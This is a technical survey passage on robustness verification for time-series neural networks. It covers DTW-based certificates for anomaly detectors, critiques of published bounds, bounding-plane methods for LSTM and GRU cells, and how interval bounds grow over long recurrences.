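Unlike the sensor faults described so far, timing faults change when values appear in a series rather than the values themselves. For example, a data logger's clock may run late, or a pump may take longer to complete its cycle on a cold morning. *Diffeomorphic Transformations for Time Series Analysis* (2023) distinguishes a shift, which moves the start of a series, from uniform scaling, which stretches the whole series, and warping, which stretches some parts more than others. All three can produce large Euclidean distances between curves that an engineer would call the same.

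### Dynamic time warping

Take a pulse recorded over six time steps, the same pulse one step later, and a recording with no pulse:

a = (0, 0, 5, 0, 0, 0)
b = (0, 0, 0, 5, 0, 0)
c = (0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0)

The Euclidean distance from a to b, the delayed pulse, is √(5² + 5²) ≈ 7.07, while the distance from a to c, the recording without a pulse, is only 5. Any Euclidean ball around a that contains b therefore also contains c. A correct pulse detector must classify a and c differently, so no Euclidean certificate around a can extend as far as b.

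Dynamic time warping (DTW) compares two series after aligning their time steps. An alignment is a list of index pairs (i, j) that starts at (1, 1) and ends at (T, T), where T is the length of the series. From one pair to the next, i or j or both increase by one. The DTW distance is the smallest total cost of any alignment:

DTW(x, x′) = min √( Σ (xᵢ − x′ⱼ)² ), summed over the pairs in the alignment.

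For a and b, the alignment (1,1), (2,2), (2,3), (3,4), (4,5), (5,6), (6,6) pairs the two fives and matches every zero with a zero, so the distance is 0. For a and c, the five has to pair with a zero, so the distance is 5. The delay therefore doesn't increase the DTW distance, but the loss of the pulse does. Users normally also choose a warping window w and allow only pairs with |i − j| ≤ w, because otherwise the pulse could move almost anywhere without increasing the distance.

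A delay can produce a nonzero DTW distance, because DTW must pair the first readings of the two signals with each other, and the last readings with each other. If a signal rises by one unit per step, a one-step delay leaves a difference of one unit at each end of the window, so the DTW distance is √2, or about 1.41. In a window of 50 steps, the Euclidean distance for the same delay is about 7.07.

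### Certificates for statistical features

Belkhouja and Doppa (2022) proposed an earlier alternative to Euclidean distance in *Adversarial Framework with Certified Robustness for Time-Series Domain via Statistical Features*. They treat two series as similar if their means, standard deviations and other summary statistics are close. In one of their datasets, on chlorine concentrations, some series from different classes were at most 0.3 apart in Euclidean distance, about the size of the changes made by a standard attack.

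Belkhouja and Doppa's certificate compares two sets of noisy copies, one with mean-zero noise and one with noise that has a different mean for each channel. A formula based on the Rényi divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, then gives a bound δ on how large these means can be before the most frequent label might change. Belkhouja and Doppa state that this bound covers every series whose channel means differ from the original's by at most δ.

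The proof covers only a constant offset added to a whole channel under Gaussian noise. The broader statement can't be true for a useful classifier, because the classifier would have to give the same label to every series with the same mean, including every reordering of the same readings.

The formula also wrongly uses the noise's covariance matrix instead of its inverse, which the divergence between two Gaussians requires. For one channel with a noise variance of 0.1, this makes the bound ten times too large. The published results are therefore unreliable, including a bound of at least 1 for about 28% of the test series in a dataset of human movements. Even a corrected certificate would add little for pipelines that use z-normalisation, which already removes constant offsets.

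*Wasserstein Adversarial Examples on Univariant Time Series Data* (2023) used Wasserstein smoothing, another method from images, as a possible defence against its own attack on single-channel series. The method measures a change by how much of the signal has to move and how far, and adds noise to this movement instead of to the readings.

### Smoothing an anomaly score

*Fortifying Time Series* (Liu, Alpcan and colleagues, 2026) presented the first certificate for DTW distance. It applies to anomaly detectors, which compute a score f(x) for each window x and raise an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold γ. The aim is to find a radius e such that every series within DTW distance e of the recorded window gets the same decision as that window.

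The method starts with Gaussian smoothing. An anomaly score has no upper limit, so a few extreme values can dominate the average over the noisy copies. Liu and colleagues therefore compare a percentile of the noisy scores, by default the median, with the threshold.

Let hₚ(x) be the score below which a share p of the noisy copies of x fall, and let σ be the standard deviation of the noise. For every x′ within Euclidean distance r of x,

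h_q(x) ≤ hₚ(x′) ≤ h_s(x), where q = Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ) and s = Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + r/σ).

With σ = 0.5 and r = 1, the median score at x′ lies between the 2.3rd and the 97.7th percentile of the scores at x. So if 97.7% of the noisy copies of x score below the threshold, the smoothed detector raises no alarm for any series within Euclidean distance 1 of x.

For a classifier with two labels, r can be at most 1.23 with 1,000 samples and σ = 0.5, and the certificate holds with 99.9% confidence.

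### The Keogh envelope

The next step converts the Euclidean radius r into a DTW radius e. It uses the Keogh lower bound, a quick way to show that two series are at least a certain DTW distance apart. For each time step i, let Uᵢ be the largest and Lᵢ the smallest of the readings from xᵢ₋w to xᵢ₊w. These limits form an envelope around the series.

DTW with warping window w must pair x′ᵢ with one of those readings, all of which lie between Lᵢ and Uᵢ. If x′ᵢ lies outside this range, it therefore differs from the reading it is paired with by at least its distance to the range. The Keogh bound is the square root of the sum of the squares of these distances, and it never exceeds the DTW distance.

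Let Δᵢ be the distance from xᵢ to the farther edge of the envelope, and let

R = √(Σ Δᵢ²) and M = the largest Δᵢ.

A series can lie at Euclidean distance R from x and still be inside the envelope, where its Keogh bound is zero. If the smoothing certificate's radius r is no larger than R, the certificate doesn't extend beyond all such series, so the method returns a DTW radius of e = 0.

This excludes many ordinary signals. Suppose w is 4 and a sine wave completes one cycle in a window of 50 steps. Then R is about 2.8 times the wave's amplitude. Since r is at most 1.23, a certificate is possible only if the amplitude is below about 0.44, which is less than the standard deviation of the added noise.

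For the pulse in series a, with w = 1, the envelope extends from 0 to 5 at three time steps, so R is 5 × √3 = 8.66. A detector that distinguishes a from the empty recording c has an r below 5, so it always gets e = 0. Liu and colleagues suggest tighter lower bounds as future work, but these wouldn't help here, because the delayed pulse b is at DTW distance zero from a but lies outside any Euclidean ball around a that excludes c.

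The conversion certifies no new inputs. It shows that every series within DTW distance e is also within Euclidean distance r, so the Euclidean certificate already covered them.

### The radius that the proof supports

For r > R, Liu and colleagues give the DTW radius as

e = √(M² + r² − R²) − M.

They derive it by looking for the series outside the Euclidean ball with the smallest Keogh bound. In the appendix, they assume that this series moves to the edge of the envelope at every time step and goes beyond it at only one, the step where Δᵢ is largest. They give no argument for this assumption, which is false. With R = 0.6, M = 0.2 and r = 1, going beyond the envelope at one step gives a bound of 0.62. Spreading the excess over all steps in proportion to Δᵢ gives a smaller bound, r − R = 0.4.

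The point of the envelope nearest to x′ is at most R from x, and its distance from x′ is the Keogh bound. The distance from x to x′ is thus at most R plus the Keogh bound. If x′ lies outside the ball, that distance exceeds r, so the bound exceeds r − R. The method therefore supports a radius of e = r − R.

A small example shows that the published formula can certify a decision that changes. The nine readings are 0.2, 0.4, and so on up to 1.8, and w = 1, so R is 0.6 and M is 0.2. The detector raises an alarm if the sum of the readings exceeds 12. The sum is 9, and adding one third to every reading gives the nearest series that reaches 12, at a Euclidean distance of 1. Smoothing leaves the median of the sum unchanged, so r is 1.

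Adding 0.335 to every reading brings the sum to 12.015, and the detector raises an alarm. But the DTW distance from the original series is only 0.608, because warping can pair most of the raised readings with the original's next reading, which is just 0.135 lower. This contradicts the published formula, which rules out an alarm within a distance of 0.62, but is consistent with the corrected radius of 0.4.

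The error is largest when r is only slightly above R. The published radius is then too large by a factor of about R/M, which is 7 for a signal that varies equally throughout a 50-step window. The share of windows with a positive radius doesn't change, since both formulas are positive exactly when r exceeds R.

### Measured results

Liu and colleagues tested the method on eight datasets with three existing anomaly detectors, COUTA, TimesNet and DeepSVDDTS. They used windows of 50 steps, a warping window of 4, noise with σ = 0.5, and 1,000 samples per window. The table gives the share of test windows with a positive DTW radius, followed by the mean radius from the published formula.

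| Dataset | Channels | COUTA | TimesNet | DeepSVDDTS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SMAP (satellite) | 25 | 51%, 0.037 | 51%, 0.039 | 54%, 0.052 |
| MSL (Mars rover) | 55 | 56%, 0.057 | 62%, 0.056 | 74%, 0.123 |
| SMD (computer servers) | 25 | 78%, 0.083 | 57%, 0.032 | 94%, 0.255 |
| SWAN (space weather) | 38 | 15%, 0.022 | 11%, 0.013 | 71%, 0.227 |
| CREDITCARD (payments) | 29 | 99.9%, 0.232 | 52%, 0.028 | 92%, 0.105 |
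| WATER (water quality) | 9 | 95%, 0.070 | 99%, 0.120 | 99%, 0.189 |
| UCR-1 | 1 | 69%, 0.177 | 25%, 0.011 | 75%, 0.351 |
| UCR-2 | 1 | 39%, 0.022 | 52%, 0.036 | 46%, 0.033 |

A high share doesn't always mean a good detector, because a detector that almost never changes its answer is easy to certify. COUTA has the highest share in the table on the payment data, but smoothing lowered its F1 score there from 0.192 to 0.003. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the fraction of anomalies found with the fraction of alarms that are correct.

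The radii are small, with more than half of the mean radii below 0.06 even before any correction, and the noise had a standard deviation of 0.5. Longer windows and wider warping both increase R and leave fewer windows with a certificate. For COUTA on the server data, the certified share falls from 93% with windows of 10 steps to 41% with 200 steps. At 50 steps, it falls from 83% to 71% when w rises from 2 to 10. Stronger noise increases the certified share but can worsen detection. On the same data, σ = 2 raised the share to 95% but cut F1 from 0.624 to 0.315.

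Some of the published radii are too large for the stated settings. The DTW radius can't exceed r, which is at most 1.23, but the largest radii reported for DeepSVDDTS on three datasets are between 2.2 and 2.4. One possible cause is an extra term in the sum in the printed formula for the confidence level. When all samples agree, the extra term removes the limit on r. If the software contains the same error, some of the certified shares are also too high.

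Liu and colleagues also attacked COUTA with a method from *Dynamic Time Warping based Adversarial Framework for Time-Series Domain* (2022), which searches for harmful changes within a given DTW distance, here 1.0. They compared their detector with one that used ordinary Gaussian smoothing and a Euclidean certificate. The table gives F1 scores.

| Dataset | Unsmoothed, no attack | Unsmoothed, attacked | Euclidean smoothing, attacked | Percentile smoothing, attacked |
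| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MSL | 0.896 | 0.694 | 0.672 | 0.784 |
| SMD | 0.575 | 0.253 | 0.392 | 0.464 |
| WATER | 0.516 | 0.240 | 0.423 | 0.525 |
| UCR-1 | 0.682 | 0.084 | 0.761 | 0.948 |

Percentile smoothing did best on all four datasets, beating Euclidean smoothing by 7 to 19 percentage points. Liu and colleagues conclude that a defence needs guarantees in DTW distance. But converting r to e doesn't change the detector's decisions, so the improvement must come from a difference in the smoothing itself, perhaps the use of a median instead of an average. On UCR-1, percentile smoothing raised F1 from 0.672 to 0.949 even without an attack.

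The certificates cover few of these attacks, since the allowed distance of 1.0 is at least five times COUTA's mean radius on each of the four datasets. The scores also seem to vary between experiments. On MSL, the smoothed detector scored 0.784 under attack but 0.706 without an attack in the main test, so part of the gain there may be chance. Finally, the scores are point-adjusted, so one alarm anywhere in an anomalous stretch counts as finding the whole stretch, and an attacker has to suppress every alarm in the stretch to hide it.

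### Deterministic proofs for time shifts

For images, deterministic verifiers can already prove robustness to rotation, translation, scaling and shearing. *Certified geometric robustness* (Cohen, Ducoffe et al., 2026) describes one such tool, Super-DeepG, developed at Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA. As an image rotates, the value of each pixel follows a curve that depends on the angle. The tool samples this curve, fits one straight line below the samples and one above, and then moves the lines apart far enough to contain the curve between the samples too. Each pixel then has linear bounds that depend only on the angle, and auto_LiRPA can pass these through the network. Super-DeepG is up to 526 times faster than its predecessor, DeepG.

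Time shifts should be easier to verify than rotations. A delay by a whole number of steps needs no verifier, because running the network on every delay of up to five steps in either direction takes only ten extra runs. For a delay by a fraction τ of one step, linear interpolation gives

x′ᵢ = (1 − τ)xᵢ + τxᵢ₋₁, with τ between 0 and 1.

This is linear in τ, so the perturbation set is a zonotope with one weight and needs no relaxation. Longer delays need one such set per step. A uniform stretch that moves the last reading by at most one step also needs only one weight.

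Warping needs a separate weight τᵢ for each time step. Linear constraints can limit how quickly the delay changes from one step to the next, and the resulting perturbation set is a star set. If all sensors use the same clock, they share these weights, so a 50-step window needs 50 weights however many channels it has. The model's main weakness is that interpolation flattens sharp peaks. Halfway through a one-step delay, the pulse of height 5 becomes two readings of 2.5.

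Nobody appears to have published such a proof for a conventional network that reads sensor windows. Studies of industrial networks have concentrated on changes in the readings. For example, in *Formal Verification of Local Robustness of a Classification Algorithm*, Longuet, Elouazzani and colleagues (2025) consulted satellite experts about a system that detects faults in reaction wheels, which turn a satellite. They chose random noise, a linear trend, missing data and a change of amplitude, and did not include timing errors.

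The closest results concern spiking networks, whose neurons communicate through pulses and can carry information in their timing. *Aggregate accuracy conceals concentrated temporal vulnerability in a spiking speech classifier* (Dikmen, 2026) cites a 2024 method by Seong and colleagues that searches a finite set of time shifts for a counterexample. Dikmen's own study checked every way of moving one input count by 5 milliseconds in 100 speech recordings, a total of 725,070 changes. The network classified 84 of the recordings correctly, but at least one change produced a wrong label for 13 of these. The other 71 are proven robust to any single change of this kind. Faster searches guided by the network's scores or gradients missed some of the 13, although they could check only a limited number of changes. Exhaustive checking quickly becomes impractical, since moving two counts at once would mean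 roughly 26 million combinations per recording.

Randomized smoothing could also cover delays, by adding noise to the delay instead of the readings. *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) added noise to the volume of spoken commands, and reached a certified accuracy of 92% for changes of up to 1 decibel and 69% for up to 4. The method requires that two changes in a row have the same effect as one combined change. This holds for volume, and for delays if the recording extends beyond the window and interpolation errors are small. With 1,000 noise samples and two labels, noise with a standard deviation of two steps could certify delays of up to 4.9 steps.

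Some networks are nearly insensitive to shifts by design. As *Diffeomorphic Transformations for Time Series Analysis* explains, shifting the input of a convolutional layer shifts its output by the same amount. The CERN classifier then averages over all time steps, which removes most of the effect of position. A shift can still change the classification because readings enter or leave at the ends of the window, which also changes the mean and standard deviation used for normalisation.

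## Bounding a gated recurrent cell

Many models for sensor data are recurrent networks, which carry a state from one time step to the next. The two common designs, the LSTM (long short-term memory) and the GRU (gated recurrent unit), control this state with gates, which are numbers between 0 and 1 that multiply other numbers. These multiplications are the main difficulty for a verifier because both factors depend on the disturbed input.

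### The LSTM and the GRU

At each time step, an LSTM combines the current readings x with two vectors from the previous step, the hidden state h′ and the cell state c′:

- input gate: i = σ(Wᵢx + Uᵢh′ + bᵢ)
- forget gate: f = σ(W_f x + U_f h′ + b_f)
- output gate: o = σ(Wₒx + Uₒh′ + bₒ)
- candidate: g = tanh(W_g x + U_g h′ + b_g)
- new cell state: c = f · c′ + i · g
- new hidden state: h = o · tanh(c)

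Here σ is the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e⁻ʸ). The matrices W and U and the vectors b hold the learned weights, and the dot multiplies two vectors element by element. The forget gate sets how much of the old cell state remains, and the input gate sets how much of the candidate enters. After the last time step, an ordinary layer turns h into scores.

A GRU has no separate cell state and only two gates:

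- update gate: z = σ(W_z x + U_z h′ + b_z)
- reset gate: r = σ(Wᵣx + Uᵣh′ + bᵣ)
- candidate: n = tanh(Wₙx + Uₙ(r · h′) + bₙ)
- new hidden state: h = (1 − z) · h′ + z · n

The new state is a weighted average of the old state h′ and the candidate n. Interval arithmetic bounds the two products separately, so it does not account for their weights summing to 1. If h′ and n are both exactly 0.5 and z lies between 0.2 and 0.8, the new state is always 0.5, but interval arithmetic gives [0.2, 0.8].

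To verify a recurrent network, a tool first unrolls it into a feed-forward network with one copy of the cell for each time step. Every copy has the same weights and receives its own slice of the input. The bounds at each step depend on those at the step before. A verifier that traces each step's bounds back to the input crosses 1 + 2 + … + 30 = 465 cells for a window of 30 steps, so the work grows with the square of the length. The bounds also loosen as they pass through more steps. For a trained GRU in *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026), the median certified radius over a distance of 1,024 steps was zero with small zonotopes and clearly positive only with much larger ones.

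### Planes instead of lines

A pair of straight lines can enclose a ReLU, sigmoid or tanh because each has only one input. But multiplying a line that bounds the sigmoid by a line that bounds the tanh gives a quadratic expression, and backward bound propagation can substitute only linear expressions.

All the products in an LSTM have one of two forms, σ(u) · tanh(v) or σ(u) · v, where u and v are the uncertain inputs. The GRU's products have the same forms, since 1 − σ(u) equals σ(−u). Plotted over the rectangle of possible values of u and v, each product is a curved surface. A verifier can enclose it between two planes:

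A₁u + B₁v + C₁ ≤ σ(u) · tanh(v) ≤ A₂u + B₂v + C₂.

*POPQORN* (Ko, Lyu and colleagues, 2019) introduced this relaxation for recurrent networks. The paper points out that two such planes always exist, because horizontal planes at the surface's highest and lowest points bound it, but these are only interval bounds. Tilted planes keep the link between the product and its inputs, but no simple formula gives the best ones, since the surface is neither convex nor concave.

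### One cell with numbers

The following small cell comes from Ryou, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks*. It has one input x between −1.2 and 1.2, two hidden units and a previous state of zero. In unit 1, the gates and the candidate all receive x itself. In unit 2 they all receive 0.5x + 1. The network returns label 2 if h₂ is larger than h₁, so a certificate has to show that h₂ − h₁ is positive for every x. Interval arithmetic gives these ranges:

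| Quantity | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Input to gates and candidate | [−1.20, 1.20] | [0.40, 1.60] |
| Gates | [0.23, 0.77] | [0.60, 0.83] |
| Candidate | [−0.83, 0.83] | [0.38, 0.92] |
| Cell state c | [−0.64, 0.64] | [0.23, 0.77] |
| Hidden state h | [−0.43, 0.43] | [0.13, 0.54] |

Interval arithmetic gives a lower bound on h₂ − h₁ of 0.13 − 0.43 = −0.30, so the proof fails even though the true minimum is 0.10. The bound is too low because it combines the value of h₂ at x = −1.2 with the value of h₁ at x = 1.2.

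Planes keep x in the calculation. For unit 2, write u for the input to a gate and v for the input to the candidate. Over the ranges in the table, these two lower planes are valid:

c₂ ≥ 0.07u + 0.27v + 0.09 and h₂ ≥ 0.04u + 0.46c₂ + 0.01.

Both u and v equal 0.5x + 1, so c₂ ≥ 0.17x + 0.43, and substituting this into the second plane gives h₂ ≥ 0.098x + 0.247. For unit 1, the upper planes

c₁ ≤ 0.11u + 0.24v + 0.23 and h₁ ≤ 0.09u + 0.27c₁ + 0.16

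give h₁ ≤ 0.185x + 0.223 in the same way. Subtracting the two results,

h₂ − h₁ ≥ −0.087x + 0.024,

which is lowest at x = 1.2, where it is −0.08. That is much better than −0.30, but still not a proof.

Unit 2 has another pair of valid lower planes, which are steeper:

c₂ ≥ 0.18u + 0.37v − 0.12 and h₂ ≥ 0.12u + 0.64c₂ − 0.16.

They lead to h₂ − h₁ ≥ 0.051x + 0.012, which is lowest at x = −1.2, where it is −0.05. So this pair fails too, but at the opposite end of the input range. Any weighted average of two valid lower bounds is itself a valid lower bound. With a weight of 40% on the first result and 60% on the second,

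h₂ − h₁ ≥ −0.004x + 0.016,

which stays above 0.01 over the whole range and proves the property. Ryou and colleagues' own planes differ slightly. They get −0.11 with one plane per bound and 0.01 after combining several.

### How the planes improved

Ko and colleagues found each plane by gradient descent, which was slow. With 16 graphics processors, certifying 1,000 inputs took about four hours for LSTMs with four time steps and a day for LSTMs with fourteen. They tested on MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, cutting each image into slices and feeding the network one slice per time step. For LSTMs with 32 hidden units and four steps, the average certified radius in the ℓ∞ norm was 0.020, while an attack needed an average change of 0.255. With fourteen steps, the figures were 0.010 and 0.315. The true robust radius lies between the certified radius and the size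 of the attack, so the uncertainty grew from a factor of 13 to a factor of 32.

*Cert-RNN* (Du, Ji and colleagues, 2021) replaced the search with explicit formulas for the bounding planes, derived separately for different input ranges. It represents the uncertain state as a zonotope, encloses each tanh curve in a sloped band, and adds the band's width to the zonotope as a new weight. *Cert-RNN* gave much tighter bounds than POPQORN and ran faster. A later zonotope method, *RNN-Guard* (2023), also covers attacks on several time steps at once.

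Ryou and colleagues' tool, PROVER, finds its planes by linear programming. It samples 100 points on the surface and computes the lower plane that stays below all of them with the smallest total gap, then does the same for the upper plane. In a second stage, it fits four more planes to triangular parts of the rectangle and combines all five with weights that sum to 1, as in the worked example. Gradient descent chooses the weights separately for each input and each competing label to maximize the final margin.

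On ten MNIST images in seven slices, both stages certified larger changes than POPQORN. For changes to the first slice, the hardest case, POPQORN took 2,160 seconds per image, PROVER's single planes took 65, and the combined planes took 348. Combining planes helps most in deeper networks. At ε = 0.01 and four time steps, PROVER certified the following shares of correctly classified images with 32 hidden units per layer:

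| LSTM layers | Single planes | Combined planes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 89% | 91% |
| 2 | 73% | 92% |
| 3 | 65% | 95% |

With one layer and seven time steps instead of four, the combined planes certified only 63%.

*Tighter Truncated Rectangular Prism Approximation for RNN Robustness Verification* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) changed the rule for choosing a single plane. Its tool, DeepPrism, minimises the volume between the upper and lower planes plus a term for the surface area of the enclosed solid. On MNIST at ε = 0.012, with four time steps and one layer of 32 units, DeepPrism certified 83% of images, compared with 45% for PROVER's single planes and 40% for RNN-Guard.

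Lin and colleagues attribute the gain to fitting the upper and lower planes together, but the area term is a more likely cause, because it favours flatter planes. Their objective adds a separate part for each plane, so fitting each plane alone would give the same result. The volume alone is often the same for different candidate planes. In the worked example, the two lower planes for c₂ have the same height at the centre of the rectangle and so leave the same volume beneath the surface, although they lead to different margins.

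The advantage is also limited to some settings. On recordings of spoken commands, DeepPrism certified at most two percentage points more than PROVER, and the choice of single plane matters little once both tools combine several planes. Fitting planes to smaller regions has a larger effect. For a two-layer network at ε = 0.020, DeepPrism certified 20% of images with PROVER's four triangles and 64% with sixteen rectangles, but the time rose from 22 to 38 seconds.

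### Whether the planes are sound

*STR-Cert* (Shao, Fesser and Kwiatkowska, 2024) uses PROVER's planes to certify networks that read text in photographs, and describes the planes from the linear program as potentially unsound. This is correct for that intermediate step, because the program only checks 100 points and the surface may dip below the "lower" plane between them.

PROVER corrects this before using the plane by computing the largest violation over the whole rectangle and moving the plane by that amount. For example, if the surface dips 0.003 below the lower plane at its worst point, the plane moves down by 0.003. The worst point can only be at a corner, on an edge, or at an interior point where both partial derivatives of the difference are zero. For σ(u) · tanh(v), the interior points are roots of a degree-four polynomial. For σ(u) · v, no interior points need checking because any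 stationary point is a saddle. Shao and colleagues describe the same correction, so their remark does not apply to the planes used in the certificate.

The argument assumes exact arithmetic, so rounding errors could invalidate a very close result. It also requires correct ranges for u and v. The worked example in Ryou and colleagues' paper gives the range of c₂ as [−0.79, 0.62], but c₂ reaches 0.77 at x = 1.2. The paper's lower plane for h₂ is valid over the correct range but not the printed one, so the printed range is probably a misprint rather than an error in the method.

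### Splitting the ranges

Branch and bound is complete for ReLU networks because a ReLU is linear on each side of a single split at zero. A product of a sigmoid and a tanh stays curved no matter how many times it is split, so splitting tightens the bounds but never makes them exact. Zero is also not always the best place to split.

GenBaB, the branch-and-bound method in *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities*, therefore computes good splitting points in advance. For each pair of lower and upper limits on a grid, it finds the point that leaves the smallest total gap between the planes on both sides, and stores it in a table. It builds this table once per model, which takes 761 seconds for an LSTM. To choose which neuron to split, it uses stored linear bounds to estimate how much each split would improve the final margin.

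The paper compares three methods on LSTMs that receive one image slice or patch per time step. The CIFAR-10 tests include only images that the basic CROWN bounds could not certify and on which an attack failed, with a limit of 300 seconds per image. The last column counts the images on which the attack failed, so no sound method can certify more than that number.

| Network | PROVER | α,β-CROWN without splitting | GenBaB | Attack failed |
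| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST, 7 steps, 32 units | 63 | 82 | 84 | 98 |
| CIFAR-10, 4 steps, 32 units | 8 | 16 | 20 | 100 |
| CIFAR-10, 4 steps, 64 units | 3 | 9 | 14 | 100 |

On MNIST, most of the gain over PROVER came from better linear bounds, and splitting verified only two more images. Splitting helped far more on Vision Transformers, where it raised the number of verified images from 1 to 49 for one network. For the two CIFAR-10 LSTMs, at least 80 of the 100 hard cases remained undecided.

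*Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement* (Lin and Hong, 2026) presents a method that starts with POPQORN's bounds and splits neurons if those bounds fail. It ranks all hidden neurons whose range includes zero using SHAP, which estimates how much each value contributes to an output score. It then splits the five highest-ranked neurons, earliest first, because a split at an early time step tightens the bounds at every later one. The method allows at most 31 splits, enough to divide all five neurons in every branch. For LSTMs, it picks the splitting point by the same smallest-gap criterion as GenBaB.

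Lin and Hong increased ε from 0.005 to 0.1 in steps of 0.001 until the bounds without splitting first failed. They then applied splitting at that ε and counted how many of the failed inputs it could certify. The table sums their results over four network widths and, for the simple recurrent networks without gates, over ReLU and tanh versions.

| Network and data | Time steps | Inputs that failed | Certified after splitting |
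| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simple recurrent, CIFAR-10 | 8 | 390 | 232 (59%) |
| Simple recurrent, CIFAR-10 | 32 | 400 | 85 (21%) |
| Simple recurrent, MNIST pen strokes | 30 | 400 | 119 (30%) |
| Simple recurrent, MNIST pen strokes | 45 | 400 | 57 (14%) |
| LSTM, MNIST | 2 | 176 | 112 (64%) |
| LSTM, MNIST | 7 | 200 | 42 (21%) |

Each success rate refers to the first ε at which the simpler method failed, so a success shows only that splitting raised the certified radius by one step of 0.001. The experiment did not measure how much further splitting could raise the radius.

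Lin and Hong also report larger margins, but their tables give only the number of certified inputs. The only margins they print are from an invented example, in which the lower bound on the margin rises from −0.03 before a split to 0.04 and 0.10 in the two branches. Splitting always took longer than computing the original bounds alone. The increase was larger for tanh than for ReLU networks because the verifier has to compute new bounding lines for tanh in every branch. Ranking the neurons took little computation compared with verifying the branches.

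### Images, speech and motion sensors

Most of these results come from images presented as sequences. A digit cut into seven slices has seven time steps of 112 pixels each, all on one scale. A typical sensor window has more steps and fewer channels, and those channels differ in kind. The pen strokes are closer to sensor data because each step records a movement from the previous point, but they were also derived from images of digits. Lin and Hong used the same ε at every step, and they list noise correlated over time among the cases they did not test.

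Speech recordings are real time series, and Ryou and colleagues certified two speech classifiers together with their preprocessing. The preprocessing uses squares to compute the strength of each frequency in a short frame, then takes logarithms. PROVER bounds the squares and logarithms with straight lines. When they used interval bounds instead, the share of spoken digits certified with single planes fell from 86% to 61% at a noise level of −90 decibels, and from 70% to 20% at −80. Loose bounds on preprocessing can therefore prevent certification, as they can with normalisation.

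The noise in these tests is extremely quiet. At −90 decibels, each sample may change by about 1/32,000 of the loudest one, roughly one level of a 16-bit recording at full volume. For the second classifier, which distinguishes 35 spoken words, PROVER certified 75% of the recordings at −110 decibels and 46% at −100, both quieter than the recording's own rounding error.

Ryou and colleagues also ran one test on motion-sensor data, using the HAPT dataset. Smartphones recorded accelerations and rotation speeds along three axes 50 times per second while people carried out everyday activities. The classifier distinguishes six activities from at most six seconds of data, cut into half-second pieces. It has four LSTM layers with 256 units each, far more than the image networks, and an accuracy of 88%. The combined planes certified more of the first 100 correctly classified inputs than the single planes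 at every noise level tested. Verification was also faster than for speech, because with six labels there are only five other labels to rule out. But the perturbation set was again a box, with the same ε for accelerations and rotation speeds.

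## How bounds grow over a long sequence

Lin and Hong found splitting less helpful on longer sequences, because relaxation errors feed back through the recurrence and add up. This matters most for models that run continuously. A network that carries its state along a live sensor stream needs a bound that is still useful after a million steps, rather than just the 50 steps of a fixed window.

In *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts*, Xie and Alanwar distinguish two ways interval bounds lose precision. Some loss happens within a time step, when the box computed for the new state is larger than the set of states the step can produce, as with the loose bounds on products of gates. Other loss happens across steps, when even the smallest box around one step's states leads to a larger box than necessary at the next step. If the recurrence damps old values, it also damps the errors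 made within earlier steps, so their total can stay limited. Loss across steps can still outweigh the damping and compound.

### The wrapping effect

In a network with two hidden units, the possible states might form a square with sides parallel to the axes. If the next time step rotates this square by 45°, interval bounds can't describe it exactly, because they can only describe boxes with sides parallel to the axes. The verifier has to enclose the tilted square in a new upright one, whose sides are 1.41 times as long and whose area is twice as large. The network can't reach the states in the new corners, but the verifier treats them as reachable and rotates them too at the next step. This growth is called the wrapping effect, and interval analysts have known about it since the 1960s.

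Xie and Alanwar give an example with the recurrence h_t = U h_(t−1) + b x_t, where U = 0.6 × [[1, 1], [−1, 1]] and b = (0.5, 0.5). Written out for the two units, with h′ for the previous state, this is

h₁ = 0.6(h₁′ + h₂′) + 0.5x and h₂ = 0.6(h₂′ − h₁′) + 0.5x.

The state starts at zero, and each input x lies between −ε and ε. Multiplying by U rotates the state by 45° and scales its length by 0.849, while each input adds a vector of length at most 0.707ε. The length of the state therefore never exceeds 0.707ε/(1 − 0.849), or about 4.7ε.

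Interval bounds miss this. If both units lie within ±r, then h₁′ + h₂′ and h₂′ − h₁′ each lie within ±2r, although they can't both be at their limits at once. The new radius is 1.2r + 0.5ε, which after t steps gives

r_t = 2.5ε(1.2ᵗ − 1).

The factor 1.2 is the shrinking factor, 0.849, multiplied by the enlargement from wrapping, 1.41. The following table compares the bound on h₁ with its true maximum, which can be calculated exactly for such a small example.

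| Time steps | True maximum of h₁ | Interval bound |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.50ε | 0.50ε |
| 3 | 1.46ε | 1.82ε |
| 10 | 2.51ε | 13.0ε |
| 30 | 3.01ε | 591ε |
| 100 | 3.03ε | 207 million ε |

Reducing the noise does little to keep the interval bound small over a long sequence. Suppose the rest of the network can tolerate a change of 1 in h₁. The bound exceeds 1 after 33 steps with ε = 0.001, and after 46 steps with ε = 0.0001.

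One remedy is to use a shape that still fits after a rotation, such as a disk. The radius of a disk around the possible states changes from ρ to 0.849ρ + 0.707ε at each step, so it never exceeds 4.7ε. Another remedy is to multiply the matrices of all the steps together before taking any bounds, which gives the exact values in the middle column. Linear bounds and zonotopes work this way, but they keep a coefficient for every past input, so they need more memory and computation as the sequence grows.

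### Three kinds of recurrence

Many newer sequence models are state-space models. Their layers update the state linearly from one time step to the next, and apply nonlinear functions between layers instead. In Mamba, the best-known of these models, and in minGRU, a simplified GRU whose gates read only the input, each unit of the state follows its own equation:

h_t = a_t h_(t−1) + u_t, with a_t between 0 and 1.

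The network computes the decay a_t and the new contribution u_t from the current input and a few before it. The update does not rotate the state. Since a_t is never negative, the largest earlier state leads to the largest new state, and the ends of one interval map to the ends of the next. Xie and Alanwar prove that boxes lose no precision across steps in such a recurrence, given the ranges of a_t and u_t. With a fixed decay of 0.9 and contributions uncertain by ±ε, the radii of the computed interval and the true range both approach 10ε.

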